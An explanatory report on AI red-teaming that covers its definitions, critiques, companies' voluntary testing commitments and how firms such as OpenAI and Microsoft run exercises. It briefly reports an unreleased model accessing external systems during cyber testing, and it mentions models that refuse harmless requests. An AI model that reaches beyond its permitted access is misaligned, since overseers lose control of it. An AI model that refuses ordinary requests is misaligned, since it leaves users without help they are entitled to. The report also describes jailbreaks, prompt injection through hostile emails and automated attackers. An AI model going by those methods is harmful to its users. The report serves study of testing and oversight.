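# Red-teaming as a corporate commitment: what AI companies promise, what they report and what can be checked

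## What is red-teaming of AI systems?

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails before someone hostile does. In AI, it is a structured attempt to make a model misbehave or cause harm so that the developer can fix the problems, and some people call it adversarial testing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind red-team new models before releasing them. Most of the public debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

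### From war games to computer security

The term "red team" dates from the Cold War. In the 1960s the US military simulated conflicts in which a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier historians in tracing the idea back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. A red team had to think as the opponent would, and so challenge its own side's assumptions. Some later red teams were told only to argue against the prevailing view, without attacking anything.

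Computer security borrowed the word but already had a related practice. By the 1970s the US government was sending "tiger teams" to break into its own shared computers, and they nearly always got in. That work grew into the penetration test. In one definition of *penetration testing* from the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assessors, "typically working under specific constraints", try to defeat a system's security features. The client names the target and the goal, and the two sides agree in advance on what the testers may touch. The result is hard to dispute because the testers either reached the customer database or didn't. After the repair, they can repeat the attack to see whether it still works.

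A red team exercise in the security sense is wider. NIST's entry for the term describes a simulated attack, under real-world conditions, on an organisation's missions and business processes. The defenders often get no warning, but everyone involved knows roughly what a break-in looks like.

### What changed with AI models

The flaws that testers look for in a language model vary widely. A flaw may be a harmful answer, such as working instructions for a weapon, a biased output, such as a hiring recommendation that changes with the applicant's ethnicity, or a dangerous capability, such as skill at finding security holes in other people's software. Some flaws appear without any attack. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers of the speech features of OpenAI's GPT-4o found cases where the model unintentionally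 imitated the user's voice.

AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can also fail through the actions they take. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with the company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers on a study of a large public competition to attack such agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that agents increasingly process outside emails and websites, which an attacker may have written.

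Someone then has to decide whether a given output counts as a failure. Feffer and colleagues distinguish "consentive" risks, where people agree that the system should never produce the output (such as leaked private data), from "dissentive" risks, where people disagree about the definition or the danger. Their standard example of a dissentive risk is hate speech. Of the 104 research papers they classified, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive risks, which shows why a pass mark is so hard to set. They think researchers have put undue effort into outputs that may be acceptable in some settings, and they mention models so cautious that they refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke. That judgement seems a little hasty, since people can disagree about where hate speech begins and still agree that plenty of it does harm.

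Even when an attack clearly succeeds, its significance can be unclear. Testers often ask a model how to build a bomb, for example, although related information is on Wikipedia. If the model answers, the test shows that its protections are brittle, but not whether anyone is in more danger.

### Three official definitions and one company's account

President Biden's order on AI, printed in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defined red-teaming loosely, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Executive Order 14148 revoked that order on January 20, 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry still repeats the first sentence of that definition, but leaves out the list of harms that followed it. NIST warns readers of its *Glossary* not to treat the definitions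 there as "official" or "preferred".

Another US agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses the term differently. Its *AI Red Teaming* limits red-teaming to third-party evaluation and treats it as one part of a larger testing programme. OpenAI's white paper (Ahmad et al.) quotes the executive order and then describes red-teaming by its purposes and methods.

| Source | What the activity is | Does it have to be an attack? | Who does it |
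|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Structured testing for flaws, including harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and misuse risks | No, though dedicated teams "most often" use adversarial methods | Often testers working with the developer |
| NIST glossary | Structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, with no list of harms | No mention of attack | Often testers working with the developer |
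| CISA | Safety and security evaluation, as a subset of wider testing | No mention of attack | A third party |
| Ahmad and colleagues (OpenAI) | Finding new risks, stress-testing protections, adding expert knowledge, independent assessment | Not always; some of it is open exploration | Staff or outsiders, by hand or with AI tools |

Whether a company can claim to have red-teamed a model depends on the definition. If a developer's own employees attack its model, that counts as red-teaming under the executive order's definition but not under CISA's. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* adds that the order's definition extends well beyond security and does not necessarily require adversarial attacks. So a company could ask its model a prepared list of questions in-house, check the answers for flaws, and truthfully say that it had done red-teaming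 as the US executive order defined it.

### Four activities under one name

Ahmad and colleagues themselves call red-teaming an "umbrella term". At least four different activities shelter under it.

Open-ended probing by experts is closest to the original idea. People who know a field question the model and follow whatever looks promising. OpenAI had scientists examine how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments, and it also looks for testers who know law, medicine or the politics of a particular region. These experts can find problems that nobody had thought to list. Their findings depend heavily on who they are and how much time they have. Feffer and colleagues describe an exercise in which time-pressed paid crowdworkers kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. Crowdworkers and members of the public typically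 had 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the exercises in the study, run before major models were released, lasted six or seven months.

In automated attack generation, one AI model writes hostile prompts in bulk, the target model replies, and often a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) grades the replies. Testers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce an output judged harmful under a stated scoring rule. This method can try far more attacks than people can, but it detects only the harms that the grader recognises. For example, a classifier trained on a collection of offensive conversations catches the kinds of offence in that collection and may miss others. Many companies combine manual and automated testing by having people write a small set of attacks and a model generate more from them.

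A fixed benchmark run puts the same questions to each model and scores the answers by the same rule, which makes models comparable in a way that expert probing cannot. But a fixed list of questions does not adapt after a refusal, as a determined person would, and a model that saw the questions in training may score better than it deserves. Government testers increasingly treat benchmark evaluation as a separate discipline. NIST sought comments on draft guidance for it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are mostly national governments, expressly excludes red-team testing from its scope, while acknowledging that testers can automate some of it. Companies have a reason, not necessarily a bad one, to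 make the distinction less clear. OpenAI turns its red-teamers' discoveries into automated evaluations, so new attacks later become routine test questions.

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do for someone with bad intentions, regardless of its protections. Experts may judge its work on specialised tasks. In a human uplift study, researchers measure whether people using the model do better at a task than people using, say, only an internet search. The International Network lists both methods separately from red-teaming. Refusals, which are a good result for the developer when testers attack a model's protections, get in the way of measuring its capabilities. The network's guide describes evaluators adjusting their prompts to reduce refusals if they want to know the upper limit of what a model can do. For the same reason, developers sometimes give experts a version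 of the model without its protections.

A company can truthfully announce that it has "red-teamed its new model for biological risk" after very different kinds of testing. Virologists may have spent months testing a version without safeguards, or a script may have sent the finished product several hundred stock questions and counted the refusals.

### Safeguards, system cards and who does the testing

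Much of this testing targets safeguards, which are measures meant to stop misuse or harmful behaviour. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or can filter its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do something its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across most requests in a harmful category, so an attacker does not need a new one for each request.

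Developers report their testing in a system card (some call it a model card), the document they publish with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and has described their work in system cards for GPT-4, o1 and others. A card may include which version of the model was tested and when, what subjects the testing covered, and who the testers were. Ahmad and colleagues present these as things a developer "might choose to disclose".

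Many companies also publish a safety framework, which is their own policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches them. A voluntary commitment is a promise made publicly, to a government or to people in general, with no penalty of its own for breaking it. The best-known example is the set of promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

A developer's own staff carry out internal red-teaming. External red-teaming uses people who are not employees, though the developer usually invites and pays them. According to OpenAI, staff can start early and see material that the company wants to keep secret, while outsiders bring knowledge that it lacks and reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Feffer and colleagues see a dilemma: an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because its employer wants the release to go ahead,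 and an external team that would recommend blocking it often has no power to do so.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models or checks its claims. How much it can learn depends on the access the developer gives it. With black-box access, evaluators can type inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour), its internal workings or its development records. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to internal systems and staff.

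Red-teaming is different from an audit, in which a third party uses non-public information to check a company's claims against evidence and a stated standard. Red-teamers look for failures but do not certify that there are none. Writers on security have warned against confusing red-teaming with auditing, because people who think they are being audited may share less about their weaknesses.

### The charge of "security theater"

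The term "red-teaming" covers so many activities that its value is open to question. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether lawmakers can base a requirement on red-teaming or whether it is "the stuff of vibes". They concluded that offering it as a cure for every possible risk comes close to security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

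They based this view on six real exercises, the 104 research papers, and the comments that companies, academics and others had sent to NIST when it asked for views on red-teaming. They found the exercises by searching public reports and news stories: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two generations of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. For each exercise, they asked who the testers were, what they were looking for, which version of the model and what resources they had, and what happened afterwards.

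The six exercises varied widely. Some organisations ran a single round and others ran several. Goals ranged from finding national security risks to finding "harmful" behaviour in general. Only three published examples of the problems they found, and only one of those released its full set of 38,961 attacks. None gave the complete cost. Every exercise found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers may have fixed the problems before release, but they often left out the details of their fixes, so it was hard for outsiders to tell. The paper warns that companies could come to use the claim that they have red-teamed a model as a stamp of approval.

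They concede that they could study only what companies had disclosed, and that firms may well use red-teaming effectively in private. In all six cases, it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They consider existing tests necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. The sample is also small, and all of it dates from 2023 or earlier. The study is therefore strong evidence that people use the term loosely in public, but weak evidence of how well any company tests today.

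Others also consider the term too loosely defined. Firms with experience of red-teaming told NIST that they wanted concrete guidance. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* that a legal testing requirement without a shared definition would be "wide open for interpretation". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the practice is too narrow. It says that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking but has become a search for flaws in individual models, and that it neglects how models, users and their surroundings interact. Both complaints can be true, because the term can cover many methods even if nearly all of them look for flaws in individual models.

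Feffer and his co-authors offer a list of questions for testers to answer before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. They also propose that any public report should at least state what resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests the model went through.

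## What have companies promised to do?

AI companies have made their red-teaming promises in a few voluntary documents, most of them short. "Red-teaming" covers many activities, so a promise to do it means little unless the document specifies who does the testing, on which models and for which risks.

### The 2023 White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. The first commitment listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security.

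The details are in the paragraph underneath. The companies will develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for all major public releases of new models within scope, and will draw on "independent domain experts". They will give significant attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making a weapon easier to develop
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting security holes
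- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- a model's ability to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The text sets no minimum for any of this. A company could meet the commitment to use "independent domain experts" by hiring two virologists for an afternoon or twenty for six months. The red-teaming commitment also doesn't require a company to fix the problems testers find, or to delay a release because of them.

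The companies separately promise to publish a report for each significant new model within scope, including "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment", and to describe their red-teaming procedures. They may withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible. This exception is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one. But the word "results" is loose enough to cover anything from a one-line summary to a full archive of attacks. In another commitment, the companies accept that weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming" and agree to offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report them.

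Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, is slightly softer, because companies commit to attend to the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This qualifier makes sense for an image generator that cannot write software, but it lets each company decide what is relevant.

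The September document also omits the July preamble, which described a duty to test products and submit them to external testing before releasing them to the public. Without it, only the phrase "fitness for deployment" in the reporting commitment implies that red-teaming comes before release.

Neither version sets a penalty for breaking the commitments or assigns anyone to check compliance. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the July announcement has no enforcement terms, although the Federal Trade Commission may still act against a company that breaks a public promise. Wang and colleagues add that nobody set up a way to monitor what the companies did. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the later revocation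 of President Biden's executive order on AI did not cancel them.

### Which models the White House promise covers

The value of the commitments depends on which models they cover. In July 2023, they applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. In September, the comparison changed to each company's own most advanced model.

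If Amazon had released a new Titan late in 2023 that was better than the old one but weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, the July wording would not have covered it, because it did not beat the industry's best model. The September wording would have covered it, as long as the old Titan was Amazon's most advanced model. Neither wording would have covered a smaller, cheaper OpenAI model that was weaker than GPT-4, no matter how many people used it.

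The September wording is narrower than the July wording in one situation. The July text compares a new model with models already *released*, while the September text compares it with the best model the company has *produced*. If a company kept its strongest model for internal use and sold a slightly weaker one that was still more capable than anything on the market, the July wording would cover the weaker model but the September wording, read literally, would not.

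The word "overall" leaves out a specialised model that is excellent at biology but otherwise mediocre, although biology is one of the listed risks. "Current" could refer to the day of signing or the day of each release. If it means the day of signing, in July 2023, the promise covers every later model that is better than GPT-4 was then, a large and growing group. If it means the day of release, the promise covers only models that are better than any already released. Davis Wright Tremaine took the promise to mean the next generation of models. The list of examples perhaps favours the signing date, but the text does not specify the date or how to measure power, so each company makes its own comparison.

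It is also unclear which wording applies to the original seven companies. Wang and colleagues describe the September change as a modification of the commitments, but the September document names no signatories and does not mention the earlier scope. Companies can test more models than they promised to, but the scope determines whether leaving a model untested breaks the commitment.

### The G7, Canadian, Seoul and Chinese texts

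Four other texts extend the promise to more companies and countries. The governments of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, wrote one of them, the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which organisations may endorse. Canada's industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, published another, the *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023). Its early signatories included the AI developer Cohere, as well as BlackBerry and the research institute Mila.

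In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments from an industry body, the China AI Industry Alliance (2024).

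The G7 code has the weakest red-teaming clause but some of the best detail. The governments call on developers to use "diverse internal and independent external testing measures" and mention red-teaming only as an example, so a developer could follow the code without doing any. The code is unusually clear about when testing should take place, which is at several checkpoints and in particular before deployment. Its list of risks is also the longest, and adds nuclear weapons, threats to democratic values and human rights, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. Under the code, developers should publish the results of any red-teaming they use to decide whether a system is ready to leave development.

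Under the one-line red-teaming clause in Canada's code, firms will "employ adversarial testing (i.e., red-teaming) to identify vulnerabilities". The clause lists no risks, doesn't mention outside testers and sets no timetable, although a neighbouring clause requires a wide variety of tests before deployment. But the code covers all generative systems with general-purpose capabilities, which would include both Amazon's improved Titan and OpenAI's smaller model. For one of its four categories of firm and system, it also includes third-party audits before release, a stronger check than anything in the White House commitments.

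At Seoul, the companies promised to have both staff and outsiders red-team their frontier models for "severe and novel threats". The White House commitments had listed bias and discrimination among the subjects for red-teaming, but the Seoul commitments put them under a general promise to research societal risks. The Seoul commitments define frontier models as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. This is a little wider than the July 2023 wording because it includes models that only equal the best, though it would still exclude the improved Titan.

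The Seoul text is firmer about how companies will act on test results. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep the risk below them. They were more cautious about involving outsiders. Risk assessments should consider external evaluations "as appropriate", and companies will explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. A company could meet the second commitment by explaining that it involves no outsiders. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four developers had separately agreed to open their systems for testing before deployment, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relayed a report that three of them had yet to give the UK's testing institute that access.

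The Chinese companies promised to have simulation and red-teaming experts test their models "prior to their release or update". Including updates matters because a developer can change a model's behaviour considerably without giving it a new name. The other texts concentrate on new models or on stages of development. The clause is also not limited to frontier models. It does not specify whether the experts are employees. The testing priorities for large models are reasoning, decision-making and reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.

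Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the Chinese commitments strongly resemble the Seoul text and were directly inspired by it. He describes both as promising red-teaming for severe threats, but the Chinese red-teaming clause does not mention severe threats, so the resemblance there is weaker than he suggests. He is more persuasive about the political background. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced the commitments, and earlier work by the same industry alliance contributed to Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company may therefore have more reason to take a voluntary promise seriously than its wording suggests.

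The Canadian government meant its voluntary code to serve until regulations arrived under a planned AI law, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct*. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued before the 2025 election, according to the law firm MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*. That left the code without the regulations it was meant to precede.

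### What the companies' own frameworks add

The Seoul signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, also promised to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks. A framework is the natural place for a company to turn a general promise into a procedure, by specifying which team attacks which version of the model and what result would stop a release.

The frameworks are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on open-ended red-teaming to identify unknown risks. They tended to commit to tests for dangers they had already named, such as chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks, and had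 no defined process for noticing new ones.

Most companies also leave themselves discretion over major decisions, including whether to pause development, by using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so one company's lower standard could give others a reason to lower theirs. Stelling and colleagues concede that they scored what companies had written down, which may not match what the companies do. A developer may well run open-ended exercises that its framework never mentions, but outsiders cannot hold it to them.

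OpenAI goes further than promising to test. Its main framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers the safeguards it expects to need and how it will "confirm internally and show externally" that they are sufficient. In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation.

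A company can also rewrite its own framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. New failures are a good reason to revise a safety policy, but Stelling and colleagues found revisions across the industry that had weakened a commitment without a clear justification. Anyone checking a promise therefore needs the version in force when the company released the model, and preferably a record of what changed.

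### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, and it fits on one page. Its four central clauses, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduced, do not mention red-teaming. The companies agreed instead to four layers of "controls and audits":

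1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer wants) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
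4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors.

A company could use red-teaming at any of the first three layers, but it could also choose another method without breaking the accord's four clauses. In other respects, the accord goes further than the 2023 commitments. Monitoring starts during training, whereas the 2023 promise concerned public releases, and directors become responsible for making sure the company acts on problems.

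The outside assessor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company builds a filter to catch half of all dangerous requests, the filter passes if it catches half. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Until they do, an "audit" under the accord could be little more than a check that a company follows its own plan. The outside assessors report to the board committee, and none of the four clauses requires publication.

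According to the accord, it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the current approach as lighter than that of June 2026, when the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release.

### The texts side by side

A dash marks a question that the text leaves unanswered.

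| Text | Who tests | Which models | Which risks | When | How much | What companies must publish | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Staff and outsiders, including independent experts | Better than the industry's best | Five listed areas | Before release, in the preamble | — | Procedures and results | — |
| White House, September 2023 | Staff and outsiders, including independent experts | Better than the company's own best | The same five, where relevant | Before release, by implication | — | Procedures and results | — |
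| G7 code (Hiroshima Process) | Staff and independent outsiders | "Most advanced" systems, undefined | Seven listed areas, as appropriate | Several checkpoints, especially before release | — | Results of red-teaming, where used | — (governments planned monitoring tools) |
| Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | — | All general-purpose generative systems | "Vulnerabilities" | — | — | Measures to identify and reduce risks, but no test results | Third-party auditors, for one of four categories |
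| Seoul (UK and Republic of Korea governments) | Staff and outsiders | Equal to or better than the most advanced | Severe and novel threats | Before release, for risk assessment in general | — | A safety framework, but no test results | — |
| China AI Industry Alliance | "Red-teaming experts", staff or outsiders | AI models in general | — | Before release or update | — | Capabilities, limits and safety measures, but no test results | — ("all stakeholders") |
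| White House accord, September 2026 | — (no red-teaming clause) | Frontier models | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; hacking by the model | During training and deployment | — | — | External auditor or evaluator; board committee |

The "how much" column is empty because no text sets a budget or a number of testers, hours or attempts. The G7's "several checkpoints" comes closest. The last column is also nearly empty, and the company usually chooses anyone listed there.

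### Should the wording be this loose?

There is a reasonable argument for leaving the details of these commitments open. The White House commitments describe model evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain why in public. If companies had promised in 2023 to spend 500 hours testing chatbots with hostile questions, they might still be doing that, and they would learn little about an agent that reads email and runs software.

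Wang and colleagues, who are critics of the White House text, point out that it applied the same promises about protecting model weights to model developers and to firms that largely do not develop models. They accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and follow one approach across several countries. Singer argues that flexible promises can set a minimum standard across an industry, including for American and Chinese firms while their governments fail to agree, but he does not regard them as a replacement for regulation.

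However, a promise has little value if it is too vague to break. Wang and colleagues found that the White House commitments contained no criteria for deciding whether a company had kept them. To score the companies, they had to divide the text into 30 yes-or-no questions. Three of these covered red-teaming: whether the company tested internally, whether it tested externally, and whether the tests covered the listed risks. Their broader worry is that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. They want each commitment to include its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

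The critics have the stronger argument, because the case for flexibility applies mainly to methods. A company may need freedom to choose its attacks and experts, but it doesn't need as much freedom to withhold how many people tested the model, for how long and on which version. Those facts are easy to report whatever the method. Changing science is also no reason for a promise to exclude a cheap model with millions of users.

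Some details, such as the attacks that worked, would have to stay private. Precise wording also has a drawback, because a company that has promised 500 hours may stop there. Still, companies cannot easily claim that firmer promises are impractical. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice already found in any of its peers' frameworks for each criterion. Their criteria cover risk management as a whole, so the figure does not show how much firmer the red-teaming clauses could be.

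## How does a company run a red-teaming exercise, and who acts on the findings?

The voluntary commitments leave nearly every practical decision about red-teaming to the company, including which risks to test, who tests them, which version of the model they use and what to do about the results. Each choice about testing can limit what the testers find, often for ordinary reasons such as a lack of time or money.

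OpenAI and Microsoft have described in some detail how they run red-teaming exercises. OpenAI's white paper, by Ahmad and colleagues, covers its work with outside testers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers the work of Microsoft's internal AI red team, which dates from 2018 and had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Both accounts come from people inside the companies, so they are better evidence of how a company designs a test than of how well the test works.

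### Choosing which risks to test

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that reads a customer's email and acts on it. Someone first has to decide what could go wrong, which security specialists call threat modelling. Ahmad and colleagues suggest giving each area of testing its own questions about what the risk is, who might suffer and who or what would cause it. For the email assistant, the questions might include whether a stranger could use a message to get private data, and whether the assistant gives bad medical advice when a customer asks about a letter from a clinic.

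At OpenAI, internal teams usually draw up the first list, because they have seen the early test results and know what the model should be able to do. Outside experts can then add to it. The weakness is that the first list influences which experts the company recruits. If nobody inside the company thinks of the letter from the clinic, the company may not recruit a doctor, the person most likely to notice the gap.

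The priorities also change with the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI focused on the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading images and bias.

Microsoft's team starts from the harm and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a favourite method of attack. Their threat model breaks each case into five parts. The table shows these parts for one of their tests, in which the team examined whether a criminal could use a leading language model to automate scams.

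| Part of the threat model | What it records | In the scam test |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or product under test | A language model connected to speech software |
| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | A scammer |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages and steps of the attack | Getting past the model's refusals, then letting it talk to the victim |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | Too little safety training |
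| Impact | The harm that could follow | Financial loss or identity theft |

The testers built a proof-of-concept system that could hold a natural spoken conversation while trying to talk someone into a risky decision. They did not measure how many people would fall for it. No existing benchmark would have led them to this risk, because benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined. This is one reason Microsoft's team insists that red-teaming and safety benchmarking are different.

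The "actor" in Microsoft's model can also be an ordinary customer who means no harm. A company that considers only criminals would not test whether a worried patient who asks an innocent question gets a dangerous answer.

Microsoft's team also decides which risks not to test for. A small model may have too little information about biological weapons to be worth testing for that risk. Skipping the test is reasonable if the company has judged the model's abilities correctly. How the model is used matters as much as its abilities, because the same model poses a much greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write a short story.

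### Choosing the testers and what they can reach

OpenAI's outside testers may be individual specialists, academic groups or firms that sell red-teaming as a service. Ahmad and colleagues recommend choosing testers with a mix of professions, educational backgrounds, ages, countries and languages that suits the product. A team that works only in English could test the email assistant for months and learn very little about how it behaves in Bengali.

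Expertise matters more as models improve. It takes a chemist to judge whether a model's answer about a dangerous chemical would work, though anyone can see that the model agreed to help. Such experts are in limited supply, and many have interests of their own. OpenAI acknowledges in its white paper that early access can give a tester an unfair advantage in research or business. Contracts can also restrict outside testers.

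The company must then choose which version of the model to hand over. Ahmad and colleagues compare four possibilities:

| What testers receive | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An early model without safeguards | What the model can do before anyone restrains it | The protections customers will have, and some abilities that later training brings out |
| A pre-release model with some safeguards | Whether refusals work, and what later training has added | The full protections of the finished product |
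| A pre-release model with safeguards on the model and the system around it | Whether filters and other protections hold | Account enforcement and monitoring, which may start only at release |
| The released product | How everything works together for real customers | Nothing in particular, but the findings come after customers already have it |

A company should have biologists test the first version of its model to learn how much damage it could do, and test a later version to learn whether its protections work. If it pays for only one round, it can answer only one of these questions. And if it tests the email assistant in May but keeps training it until July, the May results describe a model that no customer will use.

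OpenAI has given testers access to its models through an API that their own programs can call, through the product itself, and through special platforms that show several answers side by side. Each suits a different kind of work. The API lets testers run large numbers of attempts automatically, while the ordinary product shows them what customers will see.

Microsoft's experience suggests that companies should test the whole product where they can. A filter in the finished product may stop an attack that works on the model alone. The product's databases and other software also bring weaknesses that the model alone does not have. Testers who see the email assistant only as a chat window, without an inbox attached, cannot find out what it does with a hostile email.

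### Writing instructions and attacking by hand

OpenAI's instructions to testers can include a description of the model and its existing safeguards, the priority risks, and how to record results. For exploratory work, the instructions are often open-ended. More structured exercises specify the subjects to test, an imagined attacker and a format for the findings.

Structured instructions make results easier to compare and turn into later tests. They also steer testers toward particular problems, and researchers have measured how much instructions change what testers find. Open instructions steer testers less but may leave the company with a set of unrelated problems and no idea how common each one is. A company would benefit from using both, starting with the open exercise so that it can add any unexpected findings to the structured one.

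The testers then start attacking the system. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. The sophisticated methods need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model's inner workings, which customers of most commercial products don't have. Criminals tend to use whatever is easy. So a company's system could withstand every sophisticated attack in its tests and still be open to a patient amateur using simple methods.

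Microsoft's team says it has too many products to test entirely by hand, and it has built an open-source tool called PyRIT to help its staff do more testing. Two of its eight main lessons are that automation helps testers cover more risks, but that human judgement remains crucial. Another is that securing an AI system is never finished.

### Attacking by machine: GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model it had trained to attack its other models. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company built it because existing red-teaming methods could not keep up with the work, and because its latest models already did so well on the usual robustness tests that the scores were no longer informative. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) had described an earlier automated attacker, which looked for failures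 in the company's web-browsing agent so that staff could patch them.

GPT-Red concentrates on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, OpenAI's researchers began with a model that had no training in hacking and set it against several others in a self-play loop. GPT-Red tried to attack the other models, they tried to defend themselves, and both sides improved over many rounds. They practised in simulated settings that included web browsing, email, calendars and code.

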